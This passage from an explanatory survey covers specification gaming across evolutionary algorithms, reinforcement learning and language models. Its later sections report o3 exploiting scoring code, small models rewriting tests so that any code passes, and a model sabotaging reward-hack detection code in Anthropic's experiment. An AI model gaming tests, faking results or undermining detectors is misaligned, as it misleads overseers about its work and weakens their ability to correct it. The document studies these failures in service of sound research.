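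Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for counting a screen as new. The animations no longer earned repeated rewards, and the agent explored the rest of the map. The fix worked because walking to a new place changes much more of the screen than a moving flower does. It would work less well in a game where something important, such as a door opening, changes only a few pixels. Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent that perceived only that flowers were present, not exactly how they looked, would have avoided this trap. They warn, however, that it might find a similar trap among its higher-level descriptions.

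### The noisy television

The flowers are an example of the noisy-TV problem, named after a thought experiment about curious agents. A common way to make an agent curious is to train a network to predict what the agent will see next, and to reward the agent when the prediction is wrong. Errors should be large in unfamiliar places and shrink as the network learns. But *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that even a perfect predictor makes errors when the outcome is random. The expected reward is then the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If a television switches at random between eight channels, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the agent receives an expected reward of 3 bits at every step for as long as it watches, compared with none in a familiar corridor.

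*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error and soon encountered it. The first fix was to reward learning progress, the fall in prediction error over time. The error on the television is 3 bits both before and after training, so the agent now gets no reward for watching it, while a maze whose error falls from 3 bits to 1 gives a reward of 2. A later fix made the network predict only the features of the scene that the agent could affect. Researchers defeated it by giving the agent a remote control. The agent's actions now changed the channel, so the random pictures counted as something it could affect.

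Rewards for learning progress have been harder to game. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested one such reward on images of handwritten digits, where some transitions from one image to the next were predictable and others were random. The reward for both kinds fell to zero after about 150 steps. A competing method, also designed to resist noise, took about 400 steps, and until then an agent using it would have preferred the random transitions.

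Another repair adapts the potentials that Ng and colleagues used to make partial credit safe. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a small simulated world in which watching a television moved the agent at random between two states. With a strong enough curiosity reward, the agent reliably learned to watch television instead of collecting the real reward a few states away. Basing the curiosity reward on a bounded potential limited how much the agent could gain from watching. The agent then found the real reward sooner and did not get stuck. However, this kind of repair protects the best policy for some underlying reward, and a fully open-ended system has no such reward.

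### Regret between two agents

Instead of rewarding an agent for exploring, a designer can have a second program invent problems for it. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted a generator that would build mazes just beyond an agent's current ability. A generator that earns reward whenever the agent fails will build mazes with no route to the goal. Their method, PAIRED, therefore adds a second agent, the antagonist, and rewards the generator for

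regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

where the protagonist is the agent the designer wants to train. An impossible maze earns the generator nothing, because both agents score zero.

An agent that reached the goal in *M* of *T* allowed steps scored 1 − 0.9 × *M*/*T*. Suppose *T* is 250 and the protagonist fails, scoring 0. The regret is 0.82 if the antagonist needs 50 steps, but 0.46 if it needs 150. The generator therefore does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve, and it has to build harder mazes as the protagonist improves. In a hand-designed labyrinth, agents trained this way succeeded in 40% of trials. Agents trained against a generator rewarded only for making them fail succeeded in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes never succeeded.

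Dharna and colleagues report that PAIRED failed on a simulated robot. The generator could change the resistance of the robot's joints during a trial. It appeared to tell the two agents apart, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap between their scores without producing a useful challenge. The researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart. Perhaps the agents moved differently enough for the robot's state to reveal which was in control.

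In Dennis and colleagues' experiment with a one-legged hopping robot, the generator could not favour one agent over the other, because its only input was the time step and both agents received the same forces. The paper does not present this design as a repair. PAIRED kept the task solvable in this experiment, while a generator rewarded only for the agent's failure drove the agent's reward to zero.

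Dennis and colleagues tried variants of PAIRED without a fixed antagonist, including one in which whichever of two agents was doing better took that role. These variants still beat the older methods on difficult mazes but did worse than the original. Their proof that PAIRED minimises the protagonist's worst-case regret also assumes that the generator and the antagonist coordinate. The shared incentive that led to favouritism may therefore be part of what makes the method work, which is a reason to restrict what the generator can see and do rather than separate it from the antagonist.

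Regret has its own noisy-TV problem. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best score over several attempts minus the protagonist's average. Suppose a level gives a score of 1 or 0 on a coin toss, whatever the agents do, and each agent plays it four times. The antagonist's best score averages 0.94 and the protagonist's average is 0.5, so the generator receives a reward of about 0.44 for a level from which the agents can learn nothing. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that regret can favour random tasks over learnable ones in this way.

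### Puzzles with false labels

*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system that adapts MAP-Elites to generate varied, difficult Python puzzles. Each cell of its archive stands for a combination of skills from a list of 20, such as recursion or geometry, which gives about 21,700 cells. In each round, ACES picks a target cell, shows a language model three puzzles from nearby cells, and asks it to write new puzzles that require the target skills. A solver attempts each new puzzle 50 times, and ACES discards any that the solver never solves. A labelling model then decides which skills each remaining puzzle requires, which determines its cell.

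In early experiments, the generating model sometimes wrote a simple, generic puzzle but listed the requested skills in the description. The labelling model accepted the list, so the puzzle went into a cell for a rare combination of skills. The program often drew its examples from such cells, and later puzzles copied the misleading descriptions. In Dharna and colleagues' slightly different account, the false lists were comments in the code, and the problem arose in a trial that started with only three puzzles. Trivial puzzles filled most of the archive.

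Pourcel and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model describe each finished puzzle without telling it which skills the generator had aimed for, so it had no false claims to repeat. False labels could spread without the generator intending to deceive, although Dharna and colleagues say it was lying. A puzzle with a false list of skills was more likely to end up in a rare cell of the archive, and so to be used as an example for later puzzles.

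ACES kept every puzzle that the solver solved, but it drew the difficult ones as examples more often. Pourcel and colleagues noticed a way to game the measure of difficulty too. Difficulty was 100 minus the solver's percentage of successes, so a puzzle that randomly accepted any answer with a probability of 1/50 would have an expected difficulty of 98. It would also pass the rule against unsolvable puzzles about 64% of the time, because the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64. They never saw this happen. They also checked the variety of the puzzles with measures that the search had not used, a sensible precaution because selection had put no direct pressure on those measures.

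### Measuring open-endedness itself

Researchers have also looked for statistics that would show whether a system is open-ended. The best-known come from Mark Bedau and Norman Packard, who in 1992 proposed measuring "evolutionary activity". An observer chooses a type of component to follow, such as a gene or a whole genotype, and counts the time steps in which each component is present. Useful components tend to persist, so their counts grow.

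Useless components can persist by luck, so the method compares the system with a "neutral shadow". This is a second run with the same pattern of births, deaths and mutations, in which chance alone decides which organisms reproduce and die. Only activity beyond the shadow's is evidence of adaptation. By 1998 Bedau, Packard and a colleague were classifying systems by their diversity, their average activity per component and the rate at which new components became significantly active. The fossil record showed unbounded evolution by this standard, but Echo, an artificial ecosystem, did not.

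A dull system could probably pass the test. Suppose each digital organism carries a whole number and can eat only food marked with that number. Offspring occasionally carry a number that no organism has had before, and the program then creates a permanent supply of matching food. Each new kind of organism survives because it has its own food, whereas most new numbers in the shadow soon die out by chance. Diversity grows without limit as old kinds stay active and new ones keep arriving, even though the kinds differ only in their numbers.

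The statistics correctly detect that selection is preserving new components, but they do not measure whether those components are worth having. A designer who tuned a system to score well on the statistics could end up with something like the counting world.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

Zhang and colleagues think every simple formula for interest will fail in a similar way, and they quote Strathern's version of Goodhart's law in support. Rewarding learning progress avoids rewarding random noise, but it can still reward endless trivial learning, as in their example of a robot that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Their method, OMNI, keeps learning progress and adds a language model to estimate which tasks people would find interesting.

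OMNI first gives each task a weight based on how much the agent's success rate has recently changed. It counts losses as well as gains, so the agent goes back to skills it is forgetting. The language model then reads a description of the environment and a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and sorts other tasks into interesting and boring. OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and chooses training tasks in proportion to the final weights. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks all showed equal progress, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would devote 14% of the training to the interesting ones, while OMNI would devote 99.4%.

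Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. They counted 15 of its tasks as interesting and added 90 boring variations, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They trained agents ten times with each method and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Interesting and boring tasks learned, of 105 | Average success on interesting tasks |
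|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 78% |

OMNI's agents even learned more of the boring tasks, presumably because skills from the interesting ones carried over. GPT-3, the language model used as the judge, did almost as well as an ideal judge that always gave the researchers' answers. It also worked when the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of the interesting ones.

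This is good evidence that a language model can recognise repetition, which formulas often miss. It is weaker evidence about gaming, because the agent had no way to influence the judge in Crafter. The researchers had fixed the list of tasks, and the agent could not make a boring task sound more interesting.

A later experiment in a simulated kitchen gave the language model more control: GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. One task was to slice a potato with a knife. The code checked for a visible potato, then a visible knife, then a sliced potato, but not that the agent had used the knife. The simulator may enforce that anyway, but in this design an error by the model becomes an error in the specified objective. A successor, OMNI-EPIC (2025), also has a language model program the environments, so such errors can occur in more places.

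### Whether the judge becomes the new target

When a search influences what a judging model reads, it can fill its archive with candidates that the model has misjudged. This happened in ACES and in Rainbow Teaming, which searches for unsafe prompts. Pourcel and colleagues warn that all AI feedback is vulnerable to this, whether it scores quality or assigns labels.

How far a search could exploit a judge of interest depends partly on how well the judge's opinions match people's. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) measured this match for mathematics, using theorems that people had singled out in Mathlib, the main library of proofs in Lean. Contributors mark some theorems as main results, curators put some on lists, and the community names some. Gangloff tested how often various measures ranked a singled-out theorem above one from the same field that had not been singled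 out. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

For main results, the ratio of the proof's length to the statement's length was right 68.5% of the time. A language model that read only the statement was right 75.9% of the time, a weighted combination of features of the statement and proof 78.3%, and the model and features together 81.3%. No single feature did as well as the combination, and relying on one could mislead. Gangloff points out that some routine calculations are short to state but long to prove, whereas Euclid needed only a few lines to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

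Gangloff also tested the model on 1,418 papers that appeared after its release. It identified the results that authors had highlighted in their introductions slightly better than it had in older papers, so its judgement was not just memory. However, when it could also read the proofs, it beat the features only on the curated lists. He attributes this advantage to its knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach and list as landmarks. That knowledge is little help in judging a new idea.

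The judge had more trouble with close variants. Gangloff took 1,467 theorems that people had singled out and had a language model write dull versions of them, such as special cases, weaker statements and routine generalisations. With the trivial variants excluded, the judge ranked the original first in 45% of the groups, compared with 26% for a random choice. The weighted features reached 62%, but only with the text that came before the theorem in its file, which the contributors had written to lead up to it. Without that text, the features did little better than chance.

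A search produces close variants when it makes small changes to something that has already scored well. The boring tasks in OMNI were obvious repeats, which are easier for a judge to spot. If a judge picks out the original less than half the time, a search could fill its archive with dull variants without having to trick the judge.

Gangloff's main experiments also use theorems from people who were not trying to score well on his measures. The features favour long proofs that draw on several fields, so an agent rewarded by them could give a simple theorem a needlessly long and roundabout proof. A high correlation in an existing library does not rule this out. He did not train an agent against either measure, so how quickly they would fail under such training is unknown.

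Gangloff's results weaken one possible excuse for gaming, that interest is only a matter of taste. A single set of weights kept 91% to 99% of the predictive power of weights fitted separately to the contributors, the curators and the community, so if an agent's theorems bore one mathematician, they will probably bore others. He cautions that this agreement may come from a shared education, although parts of it also held in two other proof libraries.

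New definitions were the hardest to judge. The language model was right about them only 54.9% of the time, the features 60.9%, and measures of how much later work used a definition 67.7%. Gangloff suggests that an exploring agent could keep a new definition provisionally and see whether it proves useful. This resembles Lehman and Stanley's argument that nobody can recognise a stepping stone in advance. But an agent that also writes the later theorems could mention its own definitions in them any number of times. Use by other mathematicians would be better evidence, though it would take longer to collect.

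## What carries over to reinforcement learning and language models

Reinforcement learning, not evolution, produced the agents that watched flowers in Pokémon and waited for shields to recover in StarCraft. They still gamed their scores much as evolved creatures do, because the main parts of reinforcement learning have counterparts in evolution.

| Evolutionary algorithm | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on a language model |
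|---|---|---|
| Genome | Weights of the agent's neural network | Weights of the language model |
| Population | Many attempts by one agent | Several answers to the same prompt |
| Fitness function | Reward function | Test results, or a model that predicts people's ratings |
| Simulator | Environment | The prompt, the tools and the software that runs the tests |
| Selection | Gradient updates, which adjust the weights slightly | Gradient updates |

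The correspondence between selection and gradient updates is the least obvious one. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models to write code with a common method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers, each answer receives a reward *r*, and the method calculates an advantage for each:

*A* = (*r* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

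It then adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. In Wu and Tang's experiments, code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3. If one answer in a group of eight passes and the other seven only compile, the passing answer has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38 each. As in evolution, only relative scores count, so if all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

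### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of gaming in reinforcement learning, which involved the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they used it as the reward.

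The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored 20% more than human players on average.

Circling, the solution the search found, earned more points than anyone could earn by completing the course as intended. The reward therefore ranked the two solutions wrongly, and a better learning algorithm would only have learned to circle more efficiently.

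The reward was faulty only in combination with this course. Suppose the full course has 40 targets and takes 100 seconds, which is 0.4 targets per second. A circling boat that hits three targets every six seconds collects 0.5 per second. If the targets took ten seconds to reappear, circling would yield 0.3 per second, and racing would score higher under the same reward function. Dharna and colleagues likewise think the boat would probably not have circled if the course had no lagoon or if the targets had been elsewhere.

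Krakovna and colleagues blame the boat's circling on badly designed rewards for partial progress, and note that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. Potential-based rewards would have given the boat no net gain from circling. But the targets were the game's own scoring system, so removing that gain would not by itself have rewarded the boat for finishing.

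OpenAI suggested letting the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, or having people judge its behaviour. A later experiment showed that people's judgements can be gamed too. Dharna and colleagues recount that people watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The judges knew what they wanted and did not have to put it into words or numbers, but the camera angle kept them from seeing whether the hand was grasping the object.

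### The same exploits under both methods

Dharna and colleagues argue that agents trained by gradient updates also game their metrics, so gaming does not come from some quirk of mutation and selection. They compare the six-legged robot that evolved to walk on its elbows with the simulated humanoid that learned to slide along on its hips through a method that uses reinforcement learning. Trials with such humanoids normally end when the torso drops below a set height. The researchers removed this rule to see which gaits would appear. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground.

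These two cases are less independent than they look. The humanoid's training method also borrowed from novelty search and quality-diversity search, and both teams classified gaits by how long each foot touched the ground. These shared choices directed both searches toward gaits without foot contact.

Faults in simulators are better evidence. An error in Sims's collision code threw his evolved creatures into the air. OpenAI's hide-and-seek game used a different simulator and reinforcement learning. Its hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could not use it.

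In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber combined the two methods. They used gradient-based learning to train neural networks to imitate the video game Doom by predicting what would happen next, then evolved a small controller inside the imitation. According to Dharna and colleagues, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting, or that put out fireballs as they formed. Neither trick belongs to the real game. The controller was exploiting errors in the simulation, just as Feldt's brake programs had. Since similar exploits appear under all these combinations, no single algorithm can be the cause.

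### Where the comparison fails

Evolution usually selects candidates by their total score, while most reinforcement learning also uses the timing of rewards within an attempt. Every target the boat hit could reinforce the moves that led to it, so the boat could learn to circle without completing a race. Partial credit is therefore more useful in reinforcement learning than in evolution, but also more likely to lead the agent away from the intended task.

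Language models also start from a different point than evolution, which typically begins with random genomes. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about software tests and how to cheat on them. Wu and Tang gave their models permission to edit the tests but did not suggest it. From the first step of training, the models tried to rewrite the tests in a large share of their answers. In an evolutionary system, this strategy would have had to arise through chance mutations.

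A language model receives instructions as well as rewards, so what its designers tell it to do can differ from what they reward.

Finally, reinforcement learning produces a policy, which people use in situations that never arose in training. Evolved controllers can be used this way too, but an evolved lens has no behaviour that could change in a new situation.

### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

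Rudner and Toner distinguish between what designers want (the ideal specification), what they build in (the design specification) and what the system does (the revealed specification). The distinction comes from a 2018 article by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team. In CoastRunners, the design specification differed from the ideal one, and the boat's behaviour matched the design. But a system can also behave differently from its design specification when that specification is correct.

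*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

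| Case | Ideal specification | Design specification | Revealed specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Finish the race quickly | Hit targets | Hit targets |
| CoinRun with the coin moved | Get the coin | Get the coin | Reach the end of the level |

Researchers call the CoinRun failure *goal misgeneralisation*. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it as a failure in which a system in a new situation could still achieve the intended goal, at least after a little adjustment, but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random has also failed to generalise, but it does not count. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to have desires.

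Strictly speaking, an agent that runs past the coin is not gaming the metric, because it scores nothing. The boat scored well while doing the wrong thing, so the score helps to distinguish the two failures.

How often an agent gets the coin has to be compared with a suitable baseline, because an agent sometimes hits the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. Without the baseline, the 59% might suggest that the standard agent had at least partly learned the right goal. But it did not seek out the coin, and its small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

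Calling this a specification problem in the narrow sense would lead the designer to look for a fault in the reward, where there is none. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. In the broad sense, the training levels are part of the specification, so someone who blames faulty specifications can still count CoinRun as an example. But Shah and colleagues usefully distinguish feedback that is wrong, as in CoastRunners, from feedback that is right but consistent with more than one goal.

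One of their examples shows how the second kind arises. An assistant learns to book flights by searching for weights that reproduce a customer's past choices. The customer, Alice, dislikes cost, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant happens to find the weights 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive flights and night flights. The table applies both sets of weights to one of Alice's past choices and to a new choice added here for illustration.

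| Flight | Value to Alice | Value by the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New choice: cost 8, non-stop, night | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights rank the first flight highest in the past choice, so the assistant gets full marks in training. In the new choice, Alice would take the cheap day flight, but the assistant books the expensive night flight. The past choices were recorded correctly, but there were too few of them to rule out the wrong weights.

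Extra information does not always help. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its penalties, but it had learned to follow its partner, which had always worked in training.

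These examples cannot show how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and they call for systematic research on how likely it is in practice.

### Goal misgeneralisation in evolution

An evolutionary algorithm could run the flight assistant's search just as well, so evolved controllers can fail in the same way. Ellefsen's networks failed similarly. Their fitness function was right, but food and poison came in a fixed order, which let the networks succeed with a rule that failed once the order was random.

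Langosco and colleagues draw a parallel with natural evolution. Selection favours genetic fitness, but people tend to care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. The parallel covers only two levels of the three-level scheme. Selection corresponds to the design specification and people's pursuits to the revealed specification, but nobody designed the process, so there is no ideal specification, and a couple who decide not to have children are not going against any designer's intentions.

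The human case also shows that a learned substitute goal can be useful. Langosco and colleagues cite work by Satinder Singh and others, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a substitute reward. An animal gets little information during its life about how many descendants it will eventually have, but it quickly finds out whether it has eaten.

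### Measuring overoptimisation

The theorems about heavy tails show that selecting harder on a proxy can lower the true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. Measuring the resulting decline with human judges would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

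They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if its answers have the same probabilities as before and grows as they differ. One of their methods was best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. It has a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

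Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *α* describes the initial gain and *β* how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers it has fallen to 1.16, although the proxy score is still rising. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1).

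Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This supports the formula more strongly than a good fit to data they had already seen. However, the gold model was itself a stand-in for people.

Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, as in the earlier calculation with a thousand candidates. The gold score fell, so the errors must have had some other distribution or been related to the goal.

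Larger proxy models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. More surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it performed better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so in this experiment the more capable model did not exploit the proxy more.

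*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, so the decline does not depend on having a separate reward model to exploit.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far to optimise with a given amount of data. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

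√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence. They derived this limit mathematically and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. If *M* is 1,000, ln *M* is about 7, so on this rough rule a divergence much above 7 adds nothing. Doubling the attainable gain would require four times the logarithm, which means 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons.

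The formula supports both sides of the argument about specification and optimisation. Basing the proxy on more data raises the limit, as people who blame the specification would expect. But the limit rises so slowly that collecting more data soon becomes an impractical way to make stronger optimisation worthwhile.

Developers also apply selection to whole models when they test several and build on the best. Eicher (2026) simulated this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, using models that each held a set of beliefs. Every belief had a true value and a separate effect on the test score, and models with high scores left more copies. In the simplest version, raising the correlation between test effect and true value from 0 to 1 raised the average true value in the final population from −0.03 to 0.40. Changing the strength of selection only moved it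 between 0.17 and 0.23. But these models were exact copies of their parents, so strong selection could not lead to new exploits and mostly reached the same result sooner.

### The hallucinating NetHack agent

A search that can discover new behaviour may respond differently when it is made stronger. In one standard task in NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, an agent has to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods often failed. Dharna and colleagues recount how Martin Klissarov and others trained a reward model on a language model's judgements of what looks like progress, then used the reward model to guide a reinforcement learning agent. The agent succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of its attempts.

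However, the agent had stayed on the first level instead of going down to the Oracle. It killed a monster called a yellow mould and ate it. In NetHack this causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing to look like another random monster. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The success check used only what was on the screen, so it recorded a success.

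The flaw was already there, but earlier algorithms had not found it. Klissarov's team suspected that their reward model made the search more powerful and led it to rarer parts of the game. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' prediction that better algorithms will find intricate exploits that poorer ones miss. But this is a single case, and the new search also differed from the old ones in what counted as progress, so its greater power may not fully explain the discovery.

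The result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding about larger models. They held the proxy and the optimisation method fixed, and the larger model did not exploit the proxy's errors any sooner. In NetHack, the agent first had to reach a rare situation in which the checker was wrong. Better exploration matters much more for that kind of exploit.

### Gaming by models that can state the intention

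Like the boat, an evolved creature has access to its designer's purpose only through the score, so it is natural to describe such cases as a failure to tell the system what it should do. But language models can often describe what a user wants and still game the metric.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported examples of metric gaming in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). When asked to write a faster program, OpenAI's o3 produced one that searched the running software for the answer the scoring code had already computed, and returned that answer. On a set of research tasks where the scoring code was visible to o3, it gamed the scoring in about 30% of runs, compared with under 1% on a larger set of other tasks. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the user intended this sort of behaviour, and its answer was no every time.

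METR's scores had no effect on o3's weights, so a high score did not benefit o3 the way it gives an evolving creature more offspring. Its tendency to pursue the score must have come from earlier training. This makes the case partly one of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns to get high scores where they are rewarded and continues to do so where they are not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two failures can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises it badly.

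Wu and Tang tracked how such behaviour developed during training in two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Both went through the same three phases. At first the models rewrote the tests in many of their answers, but the new tests still checked the code properly, and the models' code failed them. After about ten steps the models mostly tried to solve the problems. After about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with commands that only printed a message, so any code passed.

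The models returned to gaming because solving problems legitimately earned too little reward. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, the larger model kept solving them and never went back to rewriting the tests, but the smaller model, which solved fewer, still did. They also limited how many correct answers could influence each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to gaming.

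An earlier Minecraft experiment fits this explanation. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned from videos of human players and was then trained by reinforcement learning. It found a glitch that displayed an item in its inventory without making the item, and collected the reward for making it. Another version had learned from only the first few minutes of human games, in which players reliably make basic tools. That version did not exploit the glitch, probably because it could already make the real items and use them to earn later rewards. In both experiments, greater skill at the intended task reduced gaming without any change to the reward.

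Wu and Tang also looked for signs of gaming in the models' internal activity. They compared this activity on pairs of sentences, unrelated to programming, that differed in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. The difference gave them a "shortcut" signal, which was high when a model rewrote the tests. Similar signals for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked the gaming less closely. This suggests that the models internally represent rewriting the tests as a kind of shortcut, though it does not show that they understood why a user would object.

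Wu and Tang then added the signal to the reward:

*r*′ = *r* − *α* × max(*z*, 0)

Here *z* is how far an answer's shortcut signal is above the group's average, in standard deviations, and *α* was 2 in Wu and Tang's main experiments. An answer that earns 3.5 by rewriting the test but has a *z* of 2 ends up with −0.5, less than honest code that only compiles. They report that this penalty suppressed gaming more robustly than blocking the signal while the model wrote its answers. But the signal is now part of the specified objective, so a model could learn to game the tests while keeping the signal low. Wu and Tang reduced this risk by giving no bonus for a signal below the average.

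In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues describe an experiment that separates what designers say from what they reward. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. In 12% of the trials in one evaluation, it tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking.

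The researchers repeated the training with the same reward but added a line to the prompt that permitted the cheating. The model still cheated, at a rate above 99%, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that the added line changed what the model could learn from cheating. Without the line, a model can do well by learning to disregard what people want whenever that raises its reward, but with the line, it can do equally well by learning to do what the prompt allows.

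These results count against the claim that gaming is a failure to say what one wants, in the ordinary sense of "say". o3 could state what the user wanted, and in Anthropic's experiment the wording of the prompt changed what else the model learned but did not stop the cheating. People who blame faulty specifications can answer that the reward is the specification, and that it rewarded cheating in the training runs of both Anthropic and Wu and Tang. That is correct, but it changes the claim to one about failing to reward what one wants. In an evolutionary algorithm, saying and rewarding are practically the same, because a designer can tell the population something only by rewarding it. With a language model, a designer can explain the task perfectly and still train the model to do something else.

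## Evolutionary search driven by language models

A language model can also be one part of an evolutionary algorithm. Several recent systems use one in place of random mutation to alter the candidates, which are usually computer programs. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe the loop these systems share:

1. The system picks one or more parent programs from an archive, favouring high scorers.
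2. It writes a prompt with the parent's code, a description of the problem and instructions for improving the code.
3. The language model replies with changes to the code.
4. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The system stores the program and its score in the archive, so the program can become a parent.

The system repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. It often divides the archive into several islands, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs, so that one early success does not take over the search.

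A random change usually breaks a program, but a language model can replace a whole procedure with a different one that still runs. The model's prompt also describes the problem, so the designer's intentions influence the population through both the prompt and the score. Such a search might therefore game its metric less than one that relies on random changes.

### Programs that can reach their evaluator

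Google DeepMind built FunSearch to find out whether language models could discover new knowledge. Its main test was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three points on a line. FunSearch evolved a short program that gave every point a priority, and a fixed routine used these priorities to build a set. Dharna and colleagues report that this led to the biggest increase in 20 years in the size of the largest known cap sets.

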